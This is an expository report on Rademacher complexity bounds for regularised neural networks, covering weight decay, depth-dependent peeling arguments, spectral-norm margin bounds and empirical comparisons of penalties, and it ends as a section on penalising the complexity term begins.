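# Rademacher complexity bounds for regularised deep networks, and how far smoothing arguments can tighten them

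## Rademacher complexity and the gap between training and test error

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Statistical learning theory uses it to bound how much worse a trained predictor can do on new data than on its training data. If functions in the class can match almost any pattern of random plus and minus signs on the training examples, they can also match chance patterns in a particular training set, so low training error is weak evidence of low test error.

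Theorists often use Rademacher complexity to explain regularisers, which are penalties or training procedures meant to favour simpler predictors. The most familiar is weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. In this explanation, the penalty confines training to a smaller class of predictors with lower Rademacher complexity, which lowers the upper bound on the gap between training and test error. For linear predictors, the whole argument fits on a page, including numerical values for the bound. The same steps work for deep networks, but the bounds tend to be too large to be useful.

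### Training loss, test loss and the gap

Let an example z be an input x together with its correct label y. A loss function scores each predictor f on each example, here from 0 (best) to 1. The training loss of f is its average loss on the n training examples. The test loss is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

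The gap is easy to bound for a predictor chosen before anyone looks at the data. The training loss is then an average of n independent numbers whose expected value is the test loss, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1−δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.012.

This argument fails after training, because the choice of predictor depends on the examples. *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity* (Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme case, in which the class contains all functions from the interval between 0 and 1 into itself. However many points are drawn uniformly from the interval, the class contains a function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else. If training picks this function, its average on the sample is 1 but its true mean is 0, and more data does not close the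 gap.

The classical remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training and test loss are close for every function in a class at once, including whichever one training returns. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, calls this a brute-force approach, since it may control far more functions than training would ever produce. For a finite class of k functions, the bound grows slowly with k. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each function and adding up the probabilities of failure gives a gap of at most √(ln(k/δ)/(2n)), so a class of a million functions raises the 0.012 above only to 0.029. But even linear predictors with real-valued weights form an infinite class, for which ln k is useless, and Rademacher complexity takes its place.

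### The definition, worked by hand

Give each training example an independent random sign σᵢ, plus or minus 1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on the sample z₁, …, zₙ is

R(F) = average over all sign patterns of the maximum over f in F of (1/n)·(σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)).

(Strictly speaking, the maximum is a supremum, because an infinite class may not attain it.) The quantity being maximised is the correlation between the outputs of f and the signs.

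Suppose there are two training points and three functions with outputs of plus or minus 1: f₁ outputs +1 on both points, f₂ outputs −1 on both, and f₃ outputs +1 on the first and −1 on the second. Two points have four possible sign patterns.

| Signs | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Best of f₁, f₂ | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −, + | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
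| −, − | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A class with a single function has complexity 0, however complicated that function is, because the random signs average to zero. The two constant functions together have complexity 1/2, and including the third function raises it to 3/4. Adding the one missing pattern, −1 then +1, would raise it to 1, the maximum for outputs of this size. As n grows, the complexity of the two constant functions shrinks like 1/√n, to about 0.008 at n = 10,000, while that of a class that can produce every pattern of signs stays at 1.

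Two papers from 2002 did much to establish the measure in learning theory. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, used it to bound the error of neural networks and of classifiers built by voting, for which older measures of the size of a class could be very large or infinite. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general bounds and rules for computing the complexity of a class from that of simpler classes. Both papers take the absolute value of the correlation before maximising, and Bartlett and Mendelson also multiply by 2/n where the definition above has 1/n, so constants from different papers must be converted before they can be compared. Most recent texts drop the absolute value. Telgarsky does so because a class of one function should count as simple,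 but with absolute values it can have positive complexity. In the table, f₁ alone would have a complexity of 1/2.

### The bound and its two steps

The standard theorem applies to losses between 0 and 1. Write R for the empirical Rademacher complexity of the class of losses, meaning the functions that map an example z to the loss of f on z. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the n training examples, every f in the class satisfies

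test loss ≤ training loss + 2R + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The last term depends only on n and δ, and is 0.041 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The complexity term, 2R, is of more interest because it depends on the class of networks. The theorem is classical. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves a close variant, with R averaged over samples, in a form that the proof checker Lean verifies.

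The first of the proof's two parts shows that the largest gap between training and test error over the class concentrates around its average. Replacing one training example changes each function's training loss by at most 1/n, so the largest gap also changes by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity with this kind of stability. It implies that, with probability at least 1−δ, the largest gap exceeds its average by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The same reasoning applies to R. The last term of the bound therefore counts this deviation once for the largest gap and twice for R, which enters the bound doubled. The logarithm contains a 2 because the two events share the failure probability δ.

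The remaining step, symmetrisation, shows that the largest gap is on average at most twice the average of R. It replaces the test loss with the average loss on a second sample of n fresh examples. This can only increase the average of the largest gap, because the maximising function can now depend on the second sample too. The gap is now an average of n differences, each the loss on a new example minus the loss on an old one. Old and new examples come from the same distribution, so exchanging the i-th pair flips the sign of the i-th difference without changing the average of the largest gap. We can therefore multiply the differences by random signs without changing that average either. Finally, we bound the maximum by the sum of two maxima, one for each sample. Each averages to the Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor 2. This split loosens the bound because it allows a different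 function to be chosen for each sample.

R depends only on the training sample, so the bound needs no further data. In principle, it does not need the average over all sign patterns either, because Bartlett and Mendelson show that a single random draw of signs gives nearly the right value when n is large. However, computing the maximum requires solving an optimisation problem over the whole class, which they note is hard for interesting classes. In practice, theorists replace R with an upper bound that they can calculate, and any slack in this bound adds to the slack from symmetrisation.

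A bound of this kind can be true but useless. Suppose the class can produce every possible labelling of the training inputs, and let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For each sign pattern, some function has loss 1 exactly where the sign is plus, so the best correlation averages 1/2 and the complexity term 2R equals 1. The theorem then bounds the test error rate by a number above 1, which is vacuous because no predictor's error rate can exceed 1. Daskalakis and colleagues warn that deep networks, which can fit random labels, have this problem.

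### Contraction, margins and the ramp loss

R in the theorem is the complexity of the losses, whereas constraints on weights control a predictor's scores. The contraction lemma connects the two. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Applying such a φ to the outputs of every function in a class multiplies the class's Rademacher complexity by at most L.

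The proof treats one example at a time. It first pairs the sign patterns that differ only in the sign of the first example. The two maxima in each pair are taken over functions f and g, which may differ, and the first example contributes φ(f(x₁)) − φ(g(x₁)) to their sum. This difference is at most L·|f(x₁) − g(x₁)|. We can drop the absolute value because swapping f and g leaves the other terms in the sum unchanged. This replaces φ with multiplication by L at the first example, and the same step works for each remaining example in turn. The function φ can differ between examples, which matters because the loss depends on the label.

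The error rate itself does not qualify. As a function of the score it jumps from 1 to 0, and a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. The way round is to bound a loss that lies above it. With two classes, labels y = ±1 and a single score f(x) whose sign gives the prediction, the margin on an example is y·f(x). (In general the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the two agree if the classes get scores f(x)/2 and −f(x)/2.) The ramp loss with width γ equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at margin γ. It is never below the error, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. Hence, with probability at least 1−δ, for every f in the class,

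test error rate ≤ average ramp loss on the training data + (2/γ)·R(F) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where R(F) now refers to the scores. A wide ramp makes the complexity term small but charges the predictor for every training example that it classifies correctly by less than γ. The guarantee is good when most training margins are large. Note also what sits on the right: the training ramp loss, which may be well above the training error rate. The theorem limits the gap in ramp loss, and the test error only by way of it.

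### Linear predictors

Let f(x) = w·x, with the weight vector w of length at most B and every training input of length at most b. For a given sign pattern the correlation is (1/n)·w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ), and the best w points along the signed sum with length B. Therefore

R(F) = (B/n) · average length of σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ.

The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square gives the terms ‖xᵢ‖², plus cross terms σᵢσⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ that average to zero because the signs are independent. What is left is √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²), at most b√n, so

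R(F) ≤ B·b/√n.

Only one inequality in the derivation involves the signs, and Telgarsky points out that it loses at most a constant factor. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, which is the main attraction of the approach for anyone studying models with more parameters than examples. Bartlett and Mendelson prove the same result for kernel methods, which first map the inputs into a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. There too, the bound depends on the lengths of the vectors and not on the dimension.

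### From a penalty to a constraint

The theorem concerns a class fixed in advance, such as all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B. Regularised training imposes no such limit. It minimises a sum, for instance

(average of ln(1 + exp(−y·w·x)) over the training data) + λ‖w‖²,

where the first part is the logistic loss, a common training loss for classification, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A limit on the norm follows all the same, in three steps.

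1. At w = 0 every score is zero, each example has logistic loss ln 2, and the penalty vanishes. The sum is ln 2.
2. The minimiser does at least as well as w = 0, so its sum is at most ln 2.
3. The logistic loss is never negative, so the penalty alone is at most ln 2. Hence ‖w‖² ≤ ln 2/λ.

Training can thus only return a member of the class with B = √(ln 2/λ), which depends on λ and not on the data. Put this into the linear bound, with inputs of length at most 1 and a ramp of width 1, and the complexity term is at most

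2·√(ln 2/(λn)).

For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the norm is at most 8.3 and the complexity term is about 0.17. Quadrupling either λ or n halves the complexity term. Step 2 holds for any training run that ends with a sum no higher than ln 2, even if the run does not find the exact minimiser or the problem is not convex.

The network is trained on the logistic loss, but the bound uses the ramp loss because it never exceeds 1. The logistic loss is unbounded in general, and on this class it can reach roughly ln 2 + B. In Telgarsky's version of the bound for logistic loss, the last term is multiplied by that factor, which here raises it from 0.041 to 0.37.

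The table shows the effect of λ at n = 10,000. Its last column follows because no margin can exceed B when inputs have length at most 1, so every training example has a ramp loss of at least 1 − B when B is below 1.

| λ | Largest possible ‖w‖ | Complexity term, at most | Training ramp loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 4.2 | 0.083 | 0 |
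| 1 | 0.83 | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.008 | 0.58 |

The bound in the first row is vacuous because a gap in ramp loss can never exceed 1. At this sample size, the complexity term drops below 1 only when λ exceeds about 0.0003. A strong penalty makes the complexity term tiny but forces the training loss up, so the resulting bound on test loss is still useless.

The bound gives a reason why the norm of the weights could matter more than their number, and a rate at which more data or a stronger penalty should help. But halving an upper bound need not halve the gap, or even reduce it. When λ rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the bound falls from 0.17 to 0.083, but the true gap could rise from 0.01 to 0.02. Showing that the penalty narrows the gap requires either a measurement or a lower bound on the gap without the penalty.

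Small weights alone do not improve the guarantee. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes no predicted label, and the complexity term depends only on the ratio of B to the ramp width γ, so shrinking both by the same factor leaves the guarantee unchanged. A large margin relative to the norm does improve it, and whether a predictor can achieve one depends on the data as well as the penalty.

### A radius chosen after training

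The limit √(ln 2/λ) covers the worst possible data set, so the trained weights may have a norm well below it. Suppose that λ = 0.01 and the trained weights have norm 2.3, against a limit of 8.3. We cannot then set B = 2.3 and claim a complexity term of 0.046, because the theorem requires a class that does not depend on the sample.

One can fix this by choosing a grid of radii in advance, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and applying the theorem to each, with failure probability 6δ/(π²k²) for the k-th radius. These probabilities sum to δ, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. After training, one can therefore use the smallest radius on the grid that is at least the norm of the trained weights. If the norm is 2.3, that radius is 4, the third on the grid. The complexity term is then 0.08, and with δ = 0.05 the last term rises from 0.041 to 0.054. The total is 0.13,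 compared with 0.21 using the limit derived from λ.

Rounding up to the next radius at most doubles norms above 1, and a finer grid reduces that factor. The grid adds very little to the bound, because k grows with the logarithm of the norm and enters the bound only through a further logarithm. Koltchinskii and Panchenko use the same method for the margin, with ramps of width 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This adds √(ln log₂(2/γ)/n) to the bound, which is about 0.015 for a margin as small as 1/1000 at n = 10,000. For linear predictors the two grids are interchangeable, since the bound depends on B and γ only through B/γ.

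When the radius comes from the trained weights, λ no longer appears in the bound. A network trained without the penalty would have the same guarantee if it reached the same norm and training margins.

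## Weight decay and spectral-norm penalties

The last layer of a deep network is a linear predictor that takes a weighted sum of the features computed by the layers below. The argument for linear predictors therefore applies to it unchanged. Extending the argument to the other layers, whose weights are also learned, is harder.

Write a network of depth D as

f(x) = W_D φ(W_{D−1} φ(… φ(W₁x))),

where W₁, …, W_D are matrices of weights and φ is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. The usual choice is the ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z). Suppose that each Wⱼ has Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries) at most Bⱼ, and let P be the product of these D limits. A network of depth 1 is a linear predictor, with Rademacher complexity at most P·b/√n for inputs of length at most b. The question is what extra factor depth brings.

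### Peeling off one layer at a time

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, reduce the complexity of a network of depth D to that of one of depth D−1, and repeat. Let g(x) be the vector that enters layer D−1. For the Frobenius norm, one round of the reduction goes as follows.

1. For a given sign pattern, the best W_D points along the signed sum of the features. The correlation is then B_D/n times the length of the vector Σσᵢφ(W_{D−1}g(xᵢ)).
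2. The squared length of this vector is a sum with one term for each unit, that is, for each row of W_{D−1}. Because φ(az) = aφ(z) for every a ≥ 0, the length of a row can move outside φ. This leaves a weighted sum whose weights, the squared row lengths, total at most B_{D−1}². Such a sum is largest when all the weight goes to one term, so the worst layer has a single active unit, however wide the layer is.
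3. What remains is the absolute value of the signed sum of φ(w·g(xᵢ)), for some w of length 1. The maximum of an absolute value is at most the sum of two maxima, one for each sign, and these are equal on average because the random signs are symmetric. This step costs a factor of 2.
4. The contraction lemma removes φ, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The best w then points along Σσᵢg(xᵢ), and the length of that vector is the same kind of quantity as in step 1, one layer further down.

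Each of the D−1 activation layers contributes a 2, so

R(F) ≤ 2^(D−1) · P·b/√n.

The width m drops out at step 2, as one would hope for an overparameterised network. But the depth factor is 512 at D = 10, even if every matrix has norm 1.

Networks with one unit per layer give a simple reason to suspect that the bound's dependence on depth comes from the proof. Because positive scale factors pass through a ReLU unchanged, such a network computes a single ReLU of a linear function, multiplied by a constant, and its complexity is of order P·b/√n at any depth. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, argue from this example that a satisfactory analysis should give a bound that does not depend on depth itself.

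### Peeling inside an exponential

The 2 in step 3 is unavoidable in general, so Golowich and colleagues keep it and change where it accumulates. Let S be the signed sum σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ), so that n·R(F) is the average of the maximum of S. The exponential function is convex, and Jensen's inequality gives, for any t > 0,

n·R(F) ≤ (1/t) · ln(average of the maximum of exp(t·S)).

The four steps still work inside the exponential, because the contraction lemma has a version for convex increasing functions. Each layer again costs a factor of 2, but the factors now sit inside a logarithm, where 2^D contributes only D·ln 2. After the last layer, all that is left inside is the exponential of t·P times the length of σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ. That length averages at most b√n, and flipping one sign changes it by at most 2b, so it rarely strays far from its average. The result is

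n·R(F) ≤ D·ln 2/t + t·P²b²n/2 + P·b√n.

A large t shrinks the first term and a small t the second. The best choice, t = √(2 ln 2·D)/(P·b√n), gives the theorem:

R(F) ≤ P·b·(√(2 ln 2·D) + 1)/√n.

At depth D = 10, the newer depth factor is 4.7, compared with 512 for the older one. At D = 2 the newer factor is slightly larger (2.7 compared with 2), but it is smaller from D = 3 on.

The theorem needs a positively homogeneous activation, meaning φ(az) = aφ(z) for a ≥ 0, because step 2 fails otherwise. The ReLU and leaky ReLU qualify, but tanh and the sigmoid do not. Homogeneity is not needed if one limits the sum of absolute weights into each unit instead of the Frobenius norm. For any activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and φ(0) = 0, Golowich and colleagues then get a bound of 2b√(D + 1 + ln d)/√n times the product of the new limits, where d is the input dimension.

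They can also remove the dependence on depth entirely, but the resulting bound falls only as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. If the product of Frobenius norms is moderate and a deep network still computes something non-trivial, at least one layer must be close to a rank-one matrix, which passes on a single number. Replacing that layer with an exact rank-one matrix hardly changes the network's output, and turns the network into a shallow one followed by a function of one variable. With 50,000 examples, the depth-independent bound would become tighter than the √D version at about 200 layers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

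### What weight decay guarantees at depth 10

Weight decay for a deep network adds λ(‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_D‖_F²) to the training loss. With two classes and the logistic loss, the argument for linear predictors carries over: any solution no worse than the all-zero network has squared norms that sum to at most ln 2/λ. The bound, however, depends on their product. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product is largest when the layers share the budget equally, so

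P ≤ (ln 2/(λD))^(D/2).

Neyshabur and colleagues show that this step loses nothing for ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer by c and the next by 1/c leaves the function unchanged, so any network can be rebalanced until all its layers have the same norm.

The table uses λ = 0.0005, n = 50,000, inputs of length at most 1 and a ramp loss of width 1. The complexity term is twice the bound on R(F).

| Depth D | Largest possible P | Complexity term, plain peeling | Complexity term, peeling inside an exponential |
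|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.33 | (not needed) |
| 2 | 690 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 180,000 | 42,000 |
| 10 | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁹ |

For a linear predictor the guarantee means something. At depth 10 it limits to about two billion a gap that can never exceed 1, and it would take more than 10²³ examples to bring the complexity term below 1. The improvement from 2^(D−1) to √D is worth a factor of about 100 here, which is a lot by most standards, but nearly all of the figure comes from P. (With ten classes the position is worse. The zero network then has a loss of ln 10, which multiplies the limit on P by 400.)

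At this depth and sample size, strengthening the penalty makes the worst-case argument give a usable number only for λ between about 0.037 and 0.052. The complexity term falls below 1 only once λ exceeds the lower value. From the upper value onwards, no network beats the zero network on any data set, because a network with norm product P scores at most P on any input of length 1, while its penalty is at least λD·P^(2/D).

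Norms measured after training are smaller than this worst case, which assumes that the penalty accounts for all of ln 2. If training ends with a penalised loss of 0.1, then 0.1 replaces ln 2 in the formula, P is at most 3.2 million, and the complexity term is about 135,000. Golowich and colleagues note that the guarantee can use the trained network's own norms, by applying the same grid of radii as for linear predictors. But with a ramp of width 1, the complexity term at depth 10 is below 1 only if P is below about 24, or 1.37 per layer, whereas a layer that preserves 100 dimensions has a Frobenius norm of at least 10.

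In the worst case, a cleverer proof could not do much better for the same class. If 50,000 inputs of length 1 are all at right angles to one another and labelled at random, a linear predictor with a weight vector of length √50,000 ≈ 224 can give every one of them margin 1. A ReLU network of depth 10 can copy this predictor by carrying its positive and negative parts through two units per layer, which multiplies the norm product by 32, to about 7,200. After balancing, the squared norms sum to 59, so the penalty at λ = 0.0005 is 0.03. Weight decay at this strength therefore permits networks that fit arbitrary labels on such data, and any bound that holds for the whole permitted class must be vacuous there. Real images are not at right angles, and a bound that used their geometry could be lower. Neyshabur and colleagues prove more generally that if only the total norm of the weights is limited,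 the number of examples needed must grow exponentially with depth.

### Rescaling or composition?

As a network gets deeper, the scale factors of its layers multiply and its nonlinearities compose. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, separate these two effects using a norm that depends on the function the network computes, not on how the weights represent it.

They build the class of functions with norm at most 1 recursively. At depth 1 it contains linear functions with bounded weights and offsets. At each further depth it contains all sums Σvₖφ(fₖ(x)) in which the fₖ come from the class one level down and the absolute values of the vₖ add up to at most 1, together with the limits of such sums. There is no restriction on width. For ReLU networks, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most

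2C·√((D·ln 2 + ln(d+1))/n),

where C depends only on the inputs and on the weights allowed in the first layer. This recovers the √D of Golowich and colleagues. Nakhleh and Nowak also extend the result to activations that are not homogeneous, for which they divide φ(sz) by s so that steeper features count for more. The explicit dependence on depth stays at √D up to logarithms for tanh and others with Lipschitz constant 1. For the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU whose slope slightly exceeds 1, there is an additional factor that is exponential in depth but has a base close to 1.

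For functions of a single variable, they prove a stronger result. Depth enlarges the ReLU class by at most a fixed constant, so a network of depth 100 in this class can represent little more than one of depth 2. Composition therefore adds little to the complexity once the norm is fixed, and the problem in the table comes from scale. Their comparison with weight decay confirms this. A ReLU network whose squared weights sum to Q has a norm of at most (Q/D)^(D/2), provided that the weights into each first-layer unit are suitably bounded. With Q = ln 2/λ, this equals the earlier limit on P, so the newer norm does not reduce the figure of 5 × 10¹⁰. Nakhleh and Nowak explain that some such power has to appear because multiplying all D matrices by a multiplies the function by a^D but the sum of squares by only a².

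### Spectral norms and normalised margins

The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector, while the Frobenius norm also includes the stretching in every other direction. For example, a rotation of 100-dimensional space has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. The product of the layers' spectral norms is also an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network.

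Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a bound built mainly on this product. Let ‖Wⱼ‖ be the spectral norm of Wⱼ, and let rⱼ be the sum of the lengths of its rows divided by ‖Wⱼ‖. The spectral complexity of the network is

K = ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_D‖ · (r₁^(2/3) + … + r_D^(2/3))^(3/2).

With probability at least 1−δ, for every network and every γ > 0,

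test error rate ≤ fraction of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ(b·K·ln m/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)),

where Õ hides constants and further logarithms. The activation needs only φ(0) = 0 and Lipschitz constant 1, so tanh is allowed. In the full theorem the row lengths can be those of Wⱼ minus a fixed reference matrix, which opens the way to bounds based on distance from the starting weights.

The proof uses covering numbers in place of peeling. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in a class lies within a set distance of one of them. Bartlett and colleagues first cover a single layer by approximating its matrix with an average of k matrices, each with one non-zero entry, and counting the possible averages. They then pass the approximation up through the network. An error at one layer grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of the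 layers above it, which produces the product in the bound. The logarithms of the covering numbers add up over layers, and dividing the permitted error optimally among the layers gives the powers 2/3 and 3/2. Dudley's entropy integral then converts the covering number into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

For ten layers that are each a rotation of 100-dimensional space, the product of Frobenius norms is 10¹⁰. The product of spectral norms is 1 and each rⱼ is 100, so K is 100·10^(3/2), or about 3,200. This is much smaller, but the bound is still not useful. With n = 50,000, b = 1, γ = 1 and the constants from the proof that fixes the norms in advance, the complexity term is about 58,000. The bound also still depends on depth. Golowich and colleagues point out that no rⱼ can be less than 1, so K is at least D^(3/2) times the product of spectral norms. Even if that product stays constant, the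 bound becomes trivial once D is on the order of n^(1/3), which is about 37 for 50,000 examples.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound, by reduction to the linear case. For inputs of length b, the class of ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r has a Rademacher complexity of at least a constant times r·b/√n. Any upper bound for this class must therefore include the product of the spectral norms, but their result does not settle whether the factor with the rⱼ is needed. Golowich and colleagues show that some such factor is needed by constructing a case in which limits on the spectral norms alone leave a factor of √m.

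As with linear predictors, the norms mean little without the margin, a point that *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) also makes. Scaling the weights has a larger effect on the margin in deeper networks. Doubling all ten matrices of a ReLU network multiplies every margin by 1,024 and changes no prediction. Conversely, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the margin but without the norms would be invalid, because scaling up the weights could lower it at will. The quantity that matters is the normalised margin, here the margin divided by b·K/√n.

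In 2017 Bartlett and colleagues measured normalised margins on AlexNet, trained by plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. They also trained it on random labels. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins at the end of training were similar for true and random labels, but after normalisation the random-label margins were clearly smaller. Normalised margins were larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, as expected for an easier task, and CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

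They also tracked training on CIFAR-10. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised. So the bound, though far too large, ranked these tasks sensibly and did not drift as the weights grew. This falls short of predicting the gap, and the evidence comes from one architecture.

The result for weight decay is less encouraging for the explanation that this report examines.

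Bartlett and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several strengths of weight decay, and the normalised margins did not visibly improve. If the penalty shrinks the norms and the margins in proportion, their ratio does not change, and neither does the bound. This is consistent with the test error, which weight decay improves only slightly in such experiments. But the results do not support the idea that weight decay works by lowering this bound, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open the problem of designing a regulariser that does increase normalised margins.

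### Penalising the spectral norm directly

If spectral norms matter most, one could penalise them instead of the sum of squared weights. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) tried this in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, but for a different reason. They wanted networks whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, and the product of spectral norms limits that change.

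Yoshida and Miyato's penalty is (λ/2)·(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_D‖²), with spectral norms. Weight decay penalises the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (the factors by which it stretches along its principal directions), so it shrinks all of them. The spectral penalty acts only on the largest. Its gradient is λs·uvᵀ, where s is the largest singular value and u and v are the corresponding directions. Computing these exactly at every update would be slow, so Yoshida and Miyato estimate them by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. One multiplication by each per update was enough, because the estimate carries over from one update to the next.

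They compared the penalty with weight decay, no penalty, and adversarial training, which also trains the network on inputs altered to raise its loss. The table leaves out adversarial training. The networks are standard image classifiers, STL-10 is another set of photographs, and the batch size is the number of examples per update. The gap is the smallest difference between training and test accuracy while test accuracy was above a threshold chosen for each setting.

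| Network and data | Batch size | Test accuracy: none / decay / spectral | Gap: none / decay / spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 0.898 / 0.897 / 0.904 | 0.079 / 0.074 / 0.068 |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4096 | 0.858 / 0.863 / 0.885 | 0.092 / 0.064 / 0.045 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 0.626 / 0.672 / 0.669 | 0.231 / 0.120 / 0.090 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4096 | 0.597 / 0.618 / 0.640 | 0.205 / 0.119 / 0.090 |
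| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 0.675 / 0.718 / 0.709 | 0.317 / 0.080 / 0.095 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4096 | 0.639 / 0.671 / 0.697 | 0.235 / 0.111 / 0.051 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 0.724 / 0.723 / 0.735 | 0.063 / 0.073 / 0.068 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4096 | 0.686 / 0.689 / 0.697 | 0.096 / 0.057 / 0.042 |

The spectral penalty gave a smaller gap than weight decay in seven of the eight settings and higher test accuracy in six. Its advantage was clearest with large batches. Yoshida and Miyato write that it had the smallest gap everywhere except on STL-10, but their figures show a smaller gap for weight decay when DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100 with small batches. They report one number per setting, so differences of half a percentage point may be noise.

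Both penalties also greatly narrowed the gap on CIFAR-100, in one case from 0.317 to below 0.1. However, weight decay had only a minor effect in the AlexNet experiments, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the architecture and the training set-up.

These results support the spectral margin bound only loosely, because Yoshida and Miyato measured neither margins nor K, and the penalty could have lowered both the norms and the margins. The penalty also flattened the spectrum of the weight matrices, bringing the other singular values closer to the largest. A flatter spectrum tends to raise the rⱼ, which offsets part of the fall in the product. Yoshida and Miyato did measure the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its size on test images rose and fell with the gap, but its size on training images did not predict the gap well. This favours their own explanation, based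 on sensitivity to the input, but does not rule out the one based on the margin bound.

### Weak penalties and large margins

The limit that weight decay places on P loosens as λ shrinks and disappears at λ = 0. A very weak penalty can still give the best normalised margin. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization Matters*, prove that as λ tends to 0, the normalised margin at the global minimum of the penalised logistic loss converges to the largest that any network of the same architecture can achieve. They normalise the margin by the overall norm of the weights, raised to the power D for a ReLU network of depth D.

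When some network classifies all the training data correctly, a weak penalty lets the weights grow large. The logistic loss of an example with a large margin q is close to exp(−q), so the example with the smallest margin dominates the total loss. For a given norm, the loss is therefore lowest when that smallest margin is as large as possible. The bound of Golowich and colleagues then applies, with P divided by the margin, and it has no explicit dependence on width. The maximum margin cannot shrink as the network gets wider, so the guarantee does not weaken and may improve.

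Wei and colleagues also construct a task on which the penalty provably helps. Each input has d coordinates. In the positive class, the first coordinate is +1 or −1 and the second is 0. In the negative class, the first is 0 and the second is +1 or −1. The remaining d−2 coordinates are random signs independent of the label. A network with four hidden units can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which gives every example a margin of 1.

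Both layers of this network have Frobenius norm 2, so P = 4 in the norm bound, and the inputs have length √(d−1). At depth 2 the complexity term is therefore about 21·√((d−1)/n), which falls below 1 at roughly 450 examples per dimension. The minimiser for a very weak penalty has at least as large a normalised margin as this network, so it has the same guarantee. The number of examples required for that guarantee grows in proportion to d.

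The alternative to the regularised network is the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained by gradient descent from large starting weights with no penalty. Such a network behaves like a linear predictor on features fixed by its random starting weights. It therefore cannot learn to concentrate on the two informative coordinates, and instead spreads its weight over a vast number of random features. Wei and colleagues prove that with fewer than about d² examples, every predictor of this form built from the training data has a test error above some positive constant.

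The upper bound for the penalised network and the lower bound for the kernel, an unpenalised alternative, together show a real difference between the two, which an upper bound alone could not do. This result does not extend to every network trained without a penalty. Gradient descent from small starting weights may learn the two useful coordinates without a penalty, and if plain training already finds large margins, that would also explain why weight decay had no visible effect in the AlexNet result.

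The theorem also assumes that training reaches the global minimum. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches it in a polynomial number of steps, but only for two-layer networks of infinite width. In their experiments on synthetic data, networks with an explicit penalty generalised better than those without one.

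## Using the complexity term as a penalty and smoothing its maximum

Weight decay and the spectral penalty shrink norms that appear in a generalisation bound. A more direct proposal is to add the complexity term itself to the training loss. However, this term contains a maximum over the whole class, which is too hard to compute exactly for deep networks. Even an exact value would be the same for all weights in the class, so it could not guide training. Methods of this kind therefore penalise a computable upper bound that depends on the current weights or on the settings of another regulariser, often dropout.

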